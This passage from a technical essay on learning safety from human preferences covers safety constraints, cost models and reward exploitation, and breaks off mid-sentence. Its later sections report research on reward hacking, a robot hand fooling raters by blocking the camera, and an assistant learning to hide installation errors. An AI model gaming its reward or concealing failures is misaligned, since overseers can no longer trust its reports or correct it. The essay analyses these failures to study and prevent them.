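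The best DROPJ policy used 500 comparisons at an average of 7.9 seconds each, or 66 minutes. Plain preferences took 7.1 seconds each, so the justifications added little work. When the same researchers ran ReQueST, its best policy required 102 minutes of labelling and another four hours of waiting for the computer to generate clips. DROPJ's 66 minutes don't include making the recordings. If each recorded episode took 30 seconds, like those in the world model, making them took another five hours of driving.

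Plain preferences produced faster driving than labels for the same amount of the expert's time, but they didn't clearly reduce time on the grass. With justifications added, the DROPJ car spent significantly less time on the grass over ten test drives than cars trained on plain preferences. It slowed down for turns that the others took too fast. Its return was lower than theirs, significantly so compared with the car trained on plain preferences with ties allowed.

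In that version, the expert follows the same rules for comparing clips as in DROPJ, and always prefers a safe clip to an unsafe one. The only difference is that a preference between two safe clips has a target of 1 instead of 0.75. Her answers therefore already showed that she wanted the car to stay on the road, but ordinary training lost this priority because it treated a preference for speed as equally important. This is good evidence that standard preference learning can produce an unsafe policy even when the expert's judgements are sound, and that a little extra information can help.

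The designer still has to choose the 0.75, and its effect is hard to predict when there are several kinds of harm. Kazantzidis and colleagues added potholes and other cars to the game, gave each hazard its own target, and used the target for the most serious hazard in each pair. The expert now had to answer 1,500 queries at about nine seconds each, which took nearly four hours.

In this harder game, lowering the target for ordinary preferences to 0.75 no longer gave a clear gain. The car had fewer collisions but spent more time on the grass and hit more potholes. Ordinary preferences had been helping with safety, because the expert disliked clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle, even if it hadn't hit one yet. Small changes to the other targets also mattered. Lowering the target for collisions from 1 to 0.98 made the car hit other cars more often, and those collisions pushed it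 into more potholes. A designer who chose 0.98 to mean "almost as important" would probably not expect that, but in the Bradley-Terry formula 0.98 corresponds to a gap of 3.9, while 1 sets no upper limit on the gap.

### Wrong answers and a second opinion

To test the effect of the expert's mistakes, Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted some of the answers for the simpler game and retrained the policies. When they changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, DROPJ's policies lost some return but still kept the car almost entirely on the road, while policies trained on plain preferences became much worse. DROPJ limits the damage because a wrong answer about speed can only move the target between 0.25 and 0.75.

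Wrong answers about safety were far more harmful. DROPJ partly held up when up to 10% of them were wrong but failed above 15%, as did plain preferences. The justifications protect against careless answers about style, but they make the policy depend heavily on the expert's ability to recognise danger. This is easy in the racing game, where the expert can identify grass by its green colour. A doctor judging whether an imagined course of treatment is safe could easily be wrong more than 15% of the time.

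A second person judged the same 600 pairs. Excluding pairs that either person skipped, the two disagreed on 2% of those involving an unsafe clip and on 23% of the rest. A policy trained on the second person's answers never left the road in its test drives and had a similar return. This suggests the result doesn't depend on one person's taste, although both people knew the game and the rules for judging clips well.

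### What the recordings have to show

Kazantzidis and colleagues say that the recordings should include some past failures, or staged ones such as a vehicle stopping gently against a foam barrier. Needing such recordings would be a serious limitation, because somebody would have to fail before the agent could learn safely. But in the apple arena, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall, trained a new world model, collected new ratings and found no significant change in the agent's safety.

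Near misses make this possible. The contractors were told to give the lowest score as soon as the agent got too close to the edge, and an agent that stays away from the edge doesn't need examples of falls. The robot in the busy room could learn to keep its distance from people in the same way. But some dangers come without warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where everything is fine until it lets go. They suggest recording dropped plastic cups and hoping that the world model generalises.

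Dangers that are missing from the recordings are harder to deal with. Pedestrians imagined by the world model, like simulated ones, may never stumble. A person driving the robot inside the world model can choose its actions, but not those of the people around it.

World models are also least reliable in situations with few recordings, and the expert's feedback may be missing for those same situations. In the apple arena, apples sometimes flickered in and out of view, and long clips could turn into a jumble of colours. Contractors were told to give a neutral score when they couldn't tell what was happening. In the racing game, both people skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, partly because of such glitches. If glitches are more common in unfamiliar situations, where the agent most needs guidance, the reward model will get the least feedback there.

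Sim-OPRL's penalty for disagreement among world models helps with this by keeping the policy away from situations the recordings don't cover. DROPJ has no such penalty, though a designer could add one. The penalty would not catch errors that all the world models share, and models that learn from the same recordings could well share some.

The amount of data needed depends on the task. With 25 recorded episodes instead of 600, the DROPJ car still drove almost as well and rarely left the road, even though the world model could barely reproduce a turn. With ten episodes, it could hardly drive. The car's policy still worked when the researchers changed the colour of either the grass or the road, but became much worse when they changed both. The reward model had probably learned to reward grey over green, which was enough to match the expert's judgements in every clip she saw.

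### The first real run

An agent trained in a world model takes no real action until its policy is finished, but its first real action is still a test of that policy. Ideally, a designer would first check complete runs in the world model. Rahtz and colleagues' world models didn't stay coherent long enough for this, so they chose their reward model's settings by testing agents in the arena itself, which they point out would not be possible in a real-world task. Kazantzidis and colleagues found by experiment how far ahead each method should plan. With a real car, such experiments would be dangerous unless they were run in the world model.

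Ten test drives without a mistake are also too few to rule out rare accidents, because the car could plausibly leave the road on as many as a quarter of all drives. In the game, the car loses a few points for leaving the road. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest next trying DROPJ on a real robot in a laboratory, where people could keep out of its way during the first runs.

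## Using preferences to learn safety limits

In the racing game, a preference for speed could outweigh a preference for staying on the road because a single reward combined both. Many researchers instead learn a separate cost for harm and train the policy to maximise the task reward while keeping that cost below a limit. This addresses the safety of the learned policy, which is half of the fifth premise, but the agent may still cause harm while it learns.

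### A price or a limit

Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of three policies:

| Policy | Deliveries per shift | Collisions per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 14 | 0.5 |
| Fast | 20 | 2 |

A blended score subtracts a fixed penalty for each collision. With a penalty of 3, the fast policy scores 14 and beats the medium one, which scores 12.5. With a penalty of 5, the medium policy wins by 11.5 to 10. If a better motor then lets the fast policy make 24 deliveries with the same number of collisions, its score at a penalty of 5 rises to 14. The robot switches to it and has four times as many collisions. Each collision is as harmful as before, but the extra deliveries now outweigh the penalty for the additional collisions.

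If the designer instead allows at most 0.5 collisions per shift, the medium policy is the best choice with either motor. To solve such a problem, programs usually turn it into a Lagrangian:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return, $J_c(\pi)$ the expected cost and $d$ the limit. The multiplier $\lambda$ is again the penalty per unit of harm, but the program sets it. The program raises $\lambda$ when the cost is over the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under. With the old motor and $\lambda$ starting at zero, the robot drives fast and exceeds the limit by 1.5. If the program adds the excess to $\lambda$ each round, $\lambda$ rises to 1.5, then 3, then 4.5. At 4.5 the medium policy scores highest and meets the limit exactly, so $\lambda$ stays there. With the new motor, $\lambda$ would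 rise to 7.5.

Any fixed penalty between 4 and 10 would also have worked with the old motor. With a limit, nobody has to find such a penalty, or find a new one whenever the robot changes. But the robot has no reason to do better than the limit. It would have 0.5 collisions per shift even if giving up a single delivery could prevent them all.

### Separate questions about help and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied this idea to language models. Crowdworkers first label each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then rank responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model.

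Both models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which doesn't set a zero point for the costs, so a limit of zero would be meaningless with rankings alone. To set the zero point, the method treats each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and gives that response a cost of zero. Unsafe responses should then have positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

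Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost, or learned harm score, below zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limited the average cost instead. They trained a model in three rounds, looking for new prompts that provoked harmful answers before the second and third. On their test prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers called harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also found the final model more helpful. They compared the first round, which adjusted the weight on cost during training, with runs that used seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed either safety or helpfulness, and moderate weights also did worse than the adjustable one. In the last two rounds, the cost model was wrong about whether a response was harmful about one time in seven.

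Later methods make the same trade-off in other ways. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training on the preferences. That paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates its response.

### The right order but the wrong average

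A cost model can rank every run correctly and still underestimate the average cost. Suppose the limit is 20, and seven runs out of ten cost 10 each while the other three cost 60 each. The average is 25, so the policy breaks the limit. A Bradley-Terry model that measures cost relative to the limit might give the seven runs −1.5 each and the other three +3 each. These scores agree with every comparison and every safety label, but their average is −0.15, so the policy appears to be within the limit.

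*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) argues that this happens often because harm tends to accumulate. A robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit another, so a few runs have very high costs. The Bradley-Terry model tends to spread its cost estimates symmetrically. Once it gives a fairly high probability that a run is unsafe, raising the estimated cost further barely improves the fit.

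Their method, PbCRL, corrects for this with a dead zone, which requires the cost of an unsafe run to exceed zero by a margin $\delta$. It adds the following loss to the usual loss for comparisons:

$$-\sum \Bigl[\epsilon \log \sigma\bigl(-\hat C(\tau)\bigr) + (1-\epsilon)\log \sigma\bigl(\hat C(\tau) - \delta\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\hat C(\tau)$ is the estimated cost of a run, $\epsilon$ is 1 if the expert labels the run safe and 0 if she labels it unsafe, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. For an unsafe run with an estimated cost of 3, the upward push from this loss is 0.05 without a dead zone and 0.12 with $\delta = 1$. If the dead zone raises the three harmful runs in the example from 3 to 4, the average becomes +0.15, and the program recognises that the policy breaks the limit.

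But the dead zone adds no information about how harmful those runs are. If each had a cost of 40 instead of 60, the true average would have been 19, within the limit. The expert's comparisons and labels would have been the same, so the same correction would have made the robot too cautious. The policy that crashes 1% of the time presents the same difficulty.

The right $\delta$ therefore depends on something the expert hasn't said. Li and colleagues tried four values and found that 1 worked best, which they could judge because they knew the true costs. While the policy trains, the program also adjusts $\delta$ until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share labelled unsafe. This adjustment can't determine the right $\delta$ either, because that share is 30% in both versions of the example.

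### A navigation task with a limit of 20

In the Goal task, a simulated robot drives to one target after another for 1,000 steps. Each collision with an obstacle costs 1, and the average cost may not exceed 20 per run. These are averages over five training runs:

| How the agent learned about costs | Return | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| It received the true costs | 23.5 | 20.7 |
| PbCRL | 23.4 | 18.5 |
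| Standard Bradley-Terry model with safety labels | 24.3 | 27.0 |
| RLSF, which classifies each step as safe or unsafe | 5.8 | 8.2 |

RLSF overestimated the costs and lost about three quarters of the return by avoiding them. PbCRL stayed within the limit on all six robot tasks, while the standard model exceeded it on five. On the sixth, a walking task, the standard model earned a higher return than PbCRL. PbCRL's caution also reduced its return on a box-pushing task, where it earned a third less than the agent that received the true costs.

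The standard model tends to underestimate harm, and PbCRL corrects this bias on these tasks. The explanation is less certain, because on a driving task with a blocked road, only the standard model's policy exceeded the limit, even though both methods' cost estimates were about equally far from the true distribution (5.9 for PbCRL and 6.0 for the standard model).

The experiments also gave PbCRL unusually good data. A program that knew the true costs and the limit answered all 20,000 queries on each task, and 18,000 of these were about recordings of an agent that had trained on the true costs. A designer who already had such an agent wouldn't need to learn the costs. A person, unlike the program, would struggle to label a run with 20 collisions as safe and one with 21 as unsafe. PbCRL replaces only the safety part of the reward, so the designer still writes the task reward by hand. The agent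 also still has collisions while it learns.

Li and colleagues list PbCRL's assumption of error-free feedback as a limitation. When they made 10% of the preference labels wrong on the Goal task, its estimated costs were still much closer to the true distribution than the standard model's. At 30% they were slightly further away. Li and colleagues measured only the cost estimates, so we don't know how many more collisions these errors would cause.

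### A safety test before release

A sample of responses can also look safe by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guard against this by setting some prompts aside for a final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains a language model under a stricter limit than the real one. It then scores the model's responses to the reserved prompts and calculates an upper bound on the average cost:

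$$\bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar c$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the costs of $m$ responses, and $t$ is about 1.28 for 90% confidence. Suppose the limit is zero, and the responses have an average cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 5. With 4,000 responses, the upper bound is −0.1, so the model passes. With 400, the bound is +0.12, so the program returns "No Solution Found" instead of the model.

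The chance of releasing a model whose average cost is over the limit is then at most 10%. None of 30 trials with a small language model released such a model, which is just enough to rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence. Chittepu and colleagues also trained another model once at each of five limits. Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest limits, while HC-RLHF exceeded none.

However, the guarantee applies to the learned cost, which may differ from the actual harm. If the cost model underestimates rare but severe harms, as Li and colleagues describe, a harmful language model can pass the test. HC-RLHF also trains its cost model only on comparisons, without safety labels, so a cost of zero need not mark the border between safe and unsafe. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts, but people may rephrase harmful requests to get around the model's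 training. Finally, Chittepu and colleagues count "No Solution Found" as a safe outcome, but if the developer then goes back to the earlier model, that model may be unsafe.

### Limiting the worst cases

Even an accurate average can hide a rare disaster, so risk-averse objectives give more weight to bad runs. One such objective uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst runs. Suppose one policy has a cost of 20 on every run, and another has a cost of 10 on 95% of runs and 210 on the other 5%. Both average 20, but the CVaR for the worst 5% is 20 for the first and 210 for the second, so a CVaR limit between those values would allow only the first policy.

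Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use such measures in a method called RAD. It sorts a language model's responses from least to most costly, does the same for the model it started from, and requires that

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\bigl(Q_{\text{old}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\bigr)_+\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of responses don't exceed, $w(q)$ is the weight on that quantile, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. Putting weight only on the worst 5% corresponds to CVaR. Because RAD compares the new model with the old one, adding a constant to every cost makes no difference.

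The plus sign means that only improvements count. With equal weights and $\kappa = 10$, a model could lower the cost by 12 for the mildest 90% of responses and raise it by 100 for the worst 10%. It would score 10.8 and pass, although its worst responses had become far worse. Risk is guaranteed to fall by the full $\kappa$ only if the new model is no worse anywhere in the range. Training typically comes close to meeting this condition, according to the paper.

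In tests with a three-billion-parameter language model, the cost model classified 97% of responses from the CVaR version of RAD as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the worst cases, and the reward model usually scored Safe RLHF's responses higher. On unfamiliar prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, another language model rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs.

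A risk-averse objective is sensible if the costs are right, but it gives the most weight to severe harms, whose severity is the hardest to learn from comparisons. A designer who wants to limit CVaR should probably measure the worst harms directly, for instance by recording contact force.

### People with different goals who avoid the same dangers

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, infer safety limits from people's preferences without asking them about safety. They assume that people want different things from a robot but avoid the same dangers. One person may want it to move fast and another slowly, but neither wants it in a forbidden zone. If everyone cares more about avoiding the danger than about any difference in the task, they all prefer any safe run to any unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward learned from unlimited comparisons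 would then also rank every safe run above every unsafe one.

A designer could add this learned reward to the reward for a new task, but she would have to choose how to weight the two. The learned reward also includes people's own goals. When one group supplied ten times as many answers as the others, the learned reward favoured that group's goal, and robots trained on the combined reward did worse on tasks with different goals.

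Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviours instead of rewards. A program infers a person's goal from a batch of her answers and learns a policy, called a skill, for each goal. For a new task, another policy, trained only on the task reward, chooses which skill to use at each step. If every skill avoids the shared dangers, the robot should too.

The table shows averages over six simulated environments. A task reward of 1 matches an agent that received the true safety costs, and a safety cost of 1 matches an agent that ignored safety:

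| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Equal blend of task reward and learned reward | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills, in two versions | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Separate preferences about safety | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The skills removed most of the harm even though no one was asked about safety, and they worked almost as well when one group supplied most of the answers. But separate preferences about safety led to better results on both measures, so the new method is most useful when a designer already has general preferences and can't collect new ones.

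It also depends on the crowd being right about safety. Reversing some of the answers at random increased violations but hardly changed task performance, so a designer who looked only at task performance wouldn't notice. Switching between skills can also be risky. If one skill passes a pedestrian on the left and another passes on the right, a robot that switches halfway could end up in a situation that neither skill has learned to handle.

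### Choosing among controllers that are already safe

Preferences can also have a smaller role. An engineer first proves that every controller in a family is safe, and a person then picks the one whose behaviour she likes best. Her mistakes can make the robot slow or awkward, but not unsafe.

One way to build such a family is with a control barrier function $h$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. For a wheeled robot, $h$ could be the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres. A filter changes the robot's commands as little as possible while making sure that

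$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The robot must approach the obstacle more slowly as it gets closer. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it may approach at up to 1 metre per second from two metres away and 0.25 metres per second from half a metre. With $\alpha = 2$, the limits are 4 and 1 metres per second. In theory the robot never hits the obstacle with either value, so a person can choose $\alpha$ by comparing runs.

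In practice, the robot may not be able to carry out the filter's commands. According to *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026), a high $\alpha$ can require more braking force than the robot has. A safe set designed by hand may also contain states from which the robot can't recover. If the family includes controllers with either problem, a person who likes fast driving may well choose one of them.

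But allowing for every possible error can make a robot useless. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) worked with a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles. When the filter allowed for the worst possible sensor errors, the robot was safe in simulation but made no progress towards its goal. They relaxed the guarantee and used preferences to tune four of the filter's settings. In each round, the robot tried three combinations of settings, and a user compared the runs and labelled each combination safe or unsafe. The program then avoided combinations it predicted the user would label unsafe.

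After 30 rounds in simulation, seven in a laboratory and three outdoors, the robot walked between the obstacles in a way the user liked, but its settings no longer met the conditions of the proof. The worst-case calculation had given 0.485 for one of the allowances, while the user's preferred settings in the three environments had 0.015, 0 and 0.02. Cosner and colleagues report minor safety violations in simulation. *POLAR* (2022), which presents the software behind these experiments, describes the approach as "still preserving safety guarantees", but that is true only if every setting the user can choose meets the proof's conditions.

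Their compromise was reasonable for a robot that moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second around fixed obstacles. A designer would have better reason to insist on the proof if the robot moved among people. If every controller in the family is provably safe, people are protected both during learning and afterwards, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. But the proof covers only dangers that the engineer has described in advance, so a proof about fixed obstacles doesn't cover a pedestrian who suddenly changes direction.

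### Deciding what counts as safe

Safety labels bring back part of the specification problem, because someone has to define "safe". For the robot in the busy room, one expert might label a run unsafe only if the robot touches someone, and another if it passes within half a metre, so the robot would learn different policies from them. Even with written guidelines, the crowdworkers in Dai and colleagues' study agreed with one another about safety only 67% of the time. They agreed 62% of the time when they gave a single overall preference instead, so separate questions helped a little. Like the chemotherapy rule, a written definition is at least easier to discuss than a penalty of −60.

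Labels don't determine how many unsafe runs are acceptable. In PbCRL, the average estimated cost must not exceed zero. If safe runs have an estimated cost of −2 and unsafe runs +3, the policy can meet this limit with up to 40% of its runs unsafe. If a larger dead zone raises the estimated cost of unsafe runs to +4, the maximum falls to 33%. Nobody has chosen these percentages; they follow from a training setting, much as the 0.75 in the racing game determined how strongly a preference for speed could compete with safety.

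A designer could avoid this by directly limiting the share of runs that the expert labels unsafe, for example to 1%. As with a limit on the risk of death, she could compare this limit with existing risks, such as the record of human drivers. A bruise and a death would count equally toward it, so she would need a separate, much lower limit for serious injuries. The expert would have to label far more runs to check the lower limit.

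## When the agent exploits errors in the learned reward

A safety limit protects people only if the learned cost is accurate for the runs the agent produces, and a learned reward must be accurate for those runs too. The agent learns whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that the learned reward overrates. This may be the strongest objection to replacing a hand-written reward with comparisons, because it applies even if the expert is patient and always right.

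### How a small error becomes a bad policy

The objection has three premises:

1. The reward model is accurate on runs like those the expert has compared.
2. Training moves the agent away from those runs, towards whatever scores highest.
3. Nobody corrects the model's errors on the new runs, because the expert never sees them.

It is worse for the model to score a harmful run too high than a good run too low, because the agent then learns to repeat the harm rather than only missing an opportunity.

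In an invented example, the true returns of a robot's runs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the reward model scores 99.9% of runs exactly right. In the other 0.1%, the robot runs over someone's foot. These runs have a true return of −50, but the model gives them 12. For two runs picked at random, the model still predicts the expert's choice 99.8% of the time. Now suppose the robot generates several runs and a program keeps the one with the highest learned return:

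| Runs to choose from | Chance of keeping a harmful run | Average learned return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 11.3 | −27.9 |

As optimisation increases, the true return first improves and then falls disastrously, while the learned return keeps rising. Reinforcement learning can optimise the learned return further than picking from a list can. If a policy can produce the harmful run every time, it will end up with a true return of −50.

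Language models follow a similar curve. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that true reward first rises as the model moves away from its starting point, then falls (recounted in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*).

### Accurate on the test, wrong about the task

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, looked for this failure in simulated robot tasks. Their expert was a program that compared runs using a known true reward. The runs came from a well-trained policy that took random actions anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. Comparing every pair among 40, 120 or 324 runs gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 preferences. The table shows how often the resulting policies succeeded, with the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons in brackets:

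| Task | 780 preferences | 7,140 preferences | 52,326 preferences | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 4% (94%) | 5% (96%) | 10% (97%) | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 6% (89%) | 44% (96%) | 60% (98%) | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 0% (87%) | 0.3% (92%) | 1% (93%) | 97% |

In every case the learned reward scored the failing policy above the successful one, so the policy training wasn't at fault. More preferences helped with feeding but hardly at all with scratching. The largest set of preferences came from only 324 runs, so many of its comparisons probably repeated information about similar behaviour.

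Tien and colleagues call the underlying problem causal confusion. The model rewards something that accompanies success in the recordings but doesn't cause it. In nearly all the feeding runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward moving the spoon in that direction instead of reducing its distance to the mouth. The two are equivalent until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, high rewards happened to coincide with slightly faster joint movements, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

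Several changes affected the results:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** Hiding joint speeds and other irrelevant measurements from the reward model greatly improved reaching. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the position of the spoon, which the model needs.
- **Missing inputs.** When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate was 4% instead of 97%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food.
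- **Mistakes by the expert.** Random errors in the answers made the policies much worse, while accuracy on new comparisons stayed high.
- **Complicated goals.** Scratching requires the right contact, movement and force together. More data, a larger model and error-free answers weren't enough. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched correctly.

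That last fix requires a designer to define scratching, which is work that comparisons were supposed to replace. Results were better on a running task, where the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 or more preferences. But that task's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, so a designer could easily have written it by hand.

### Why a good test score guarantees so little

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that a reward estimate can converge while the policy stays bad. They assume a Bradley-Terry expert and a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error after $n$ comparisons satisfies

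$$\lVert\hat\theta - \theta^*\rVert_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\hat\theta$ contains the learned weights, $\theta^*$ the true ones, and $C$ is a constant. The subscript $\Sigma$ means that an error counts only as far as the compared options differed in that feature. An error about something the comparisons hardly covered therefore adds almost nothing to the left-hand side, yet the policy may depend on it entirely.

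Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the usual method falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. For example, if 9,999 of 10,000 comparisons concern familiar actions and the expert mistakenly prefers a bad action in the remaining one, the reward model may rank that action first while still predicting nearly every answer well.

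In experiments, a reward model's accuracy is also a weak guide to the quality of the policy trained on it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models for a language model on data with different shares of reversed answers. They treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies. When they used reinforcement learning to train policies on the copies, the rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.61, and copies with similar accuracy led to quite different policies.

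A designer could try to choose a more relevant test for the reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy may be misleading when the test responses differ substantially from those of the model being trained. But when Wen and colleagues drew the test responses from the model they were going to train, the predictions didn't consistently improve.

### When success and failure rise together

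An agent can also exploit errors without leaving familiar behaviour. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that scores a run from camera images and a written instruction. They trained all the policies in simulation, then tested them on a real arm as well. "Wrong drawer" counts runs that opened another drawer and failed to open the middle one:

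| Further training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: success | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| On Robometer's score | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| On the simulator's measure of success | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| On Robometer's score, with other objects put back | 31% | 16% | 18% | 11% |

The second row looks good on success rate alone. In simulation beforehand, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, when the failure was a run in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. The overall figure looked good because most failures were runs in which the robot achieved little, and those are easy to recognise.

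To explain the result, Luo and colleagues use a standard formula for training with a penalty on changing the policy:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the learned score of a run and a larger $\beta$ means a heavier penalty. When the penalty is heavy, a kind of run becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all runs. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer runs 0.61 and all runs together 0.32, so training increased both. A failure doesn't need to outscore success to spread, only the runs that it replaces.

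A designer can therefore test the learned reward before training by running the starting policy a few hundred times, having someone label the failures, and checking whether any harmful kind of failure scores above the runs it would replace. The test's predictions were correct in all nine cases that Luo and colleagues examined, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training. In one block-stacking task, training raised the share of runs that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69%, as predicted. The test can't detect a failure that the starting policy never produces, such as moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

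The last row of the table shows a fix. After each run, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place and renders new images for Robometer to score, so the robot gets no credit for opening the wrong drawer. This works well, but only for training in a simulator.

### When the run looks better than it is

An expert could have spotted all of these failures by watching the robot, but sometimes the recording misleads her. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it had a grip, and the people comparing clips rewarded this. The reward model had learned their judgements correctly, so more comparisons from them would only have reinforced the mistake.

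Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. They assume that the expert sees only part of each run, forms a belief about what happened, and judges the run by its expected return under that belief. If the learner ignores this and treats her as having seen everything, it learns

$$R_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B\bigl(\tau' \mid o(\tau)\bigr)\,R(\tau')$$

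where $o(\tau)$ is what she sees of run $\tau$, and $B$ is the probability she gives to each run $\tau'$ that might have produced it. The agent then maximises how good its runs look.

One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −4, and a hidden failure −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Skipping the installation is worth 0. The log is blank after either a hidden failure or a skipped installation. If the expert thinks a blank log has a 30% chance of hiding a failure, she estimates its return at −1.8.

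| What the assistant does | True average return | How it looks to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.1 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.8 |

The assistant therefore learns to hide errors. It would learn to show them only if the expert thought the chance of a hidden failure was above two thirds. Lang and colleagues call this hiding of errors deceptive inflation, and it requires no intention to deceive.

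An expert who is too suspicious causes a different problem, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification: the agent gives up something of value to reassure the expert. An assistant might produce long logs that nobody wants to read, or a robot might take a slow route because the camera covers it. Lang and colleagues prove that if what the expert sees depends only on what happened, and the policy that looks best isn't truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these two faults. Their analysis also covers DPO, which doesn't train a separate reward model, so dropping the reward model doesn't help.

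### What the remedies can fix

New queries during training give the expert a chance to correct errors in the learned reward, and exploitation makes those errors easier to find. In the invented example, ten comparisons of random runs have only a 2% chance of including a harmful run at the start. Once 63% of the robot's runs are harmful, ten comparisons are almost certain to include one. But by then the robot has run over many people's feet, unless it was training in a simulator or a world model.

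The evidence that fresh queries help is mixed. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues compared ten new runs with one another and with the original recordings, then updated the reward and the policy. The reward model still predicted preferences well, but the policies were still poor. For language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on new human feedback slows reward hacking, but by less each time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead adapts the reward model continuously as the language model changes. It describes a reward model that had mistakenly learned to give apologies high scores.

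Penalising uncertainty discourages the agent from unfamiliar behaviour. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method scores each policy by the worst reward that is still plausible given the expert's comparisons. In their four-action problem, the gap between the method's policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Such methods generally need comparisons that cover good behaviour, or the agent will avoid that too. Zhu and colleagues add that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks.

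When reward models are neural networks, designers often train several and penalise disagreement between them, as Sim-OPRL does. This doesn't catch errors that all the models share. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) notes that reward models with the same pretraining tend to make the same mistakes. Several models trained on the feeding runs might all assign high reward to keeping the spoon moving backwards.

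Limits on departure keep the agent close to behaviour the expert has judged. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show how far such a limit can be trusted. Suppose the available reward and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ over the behaviour of a base policy. Then

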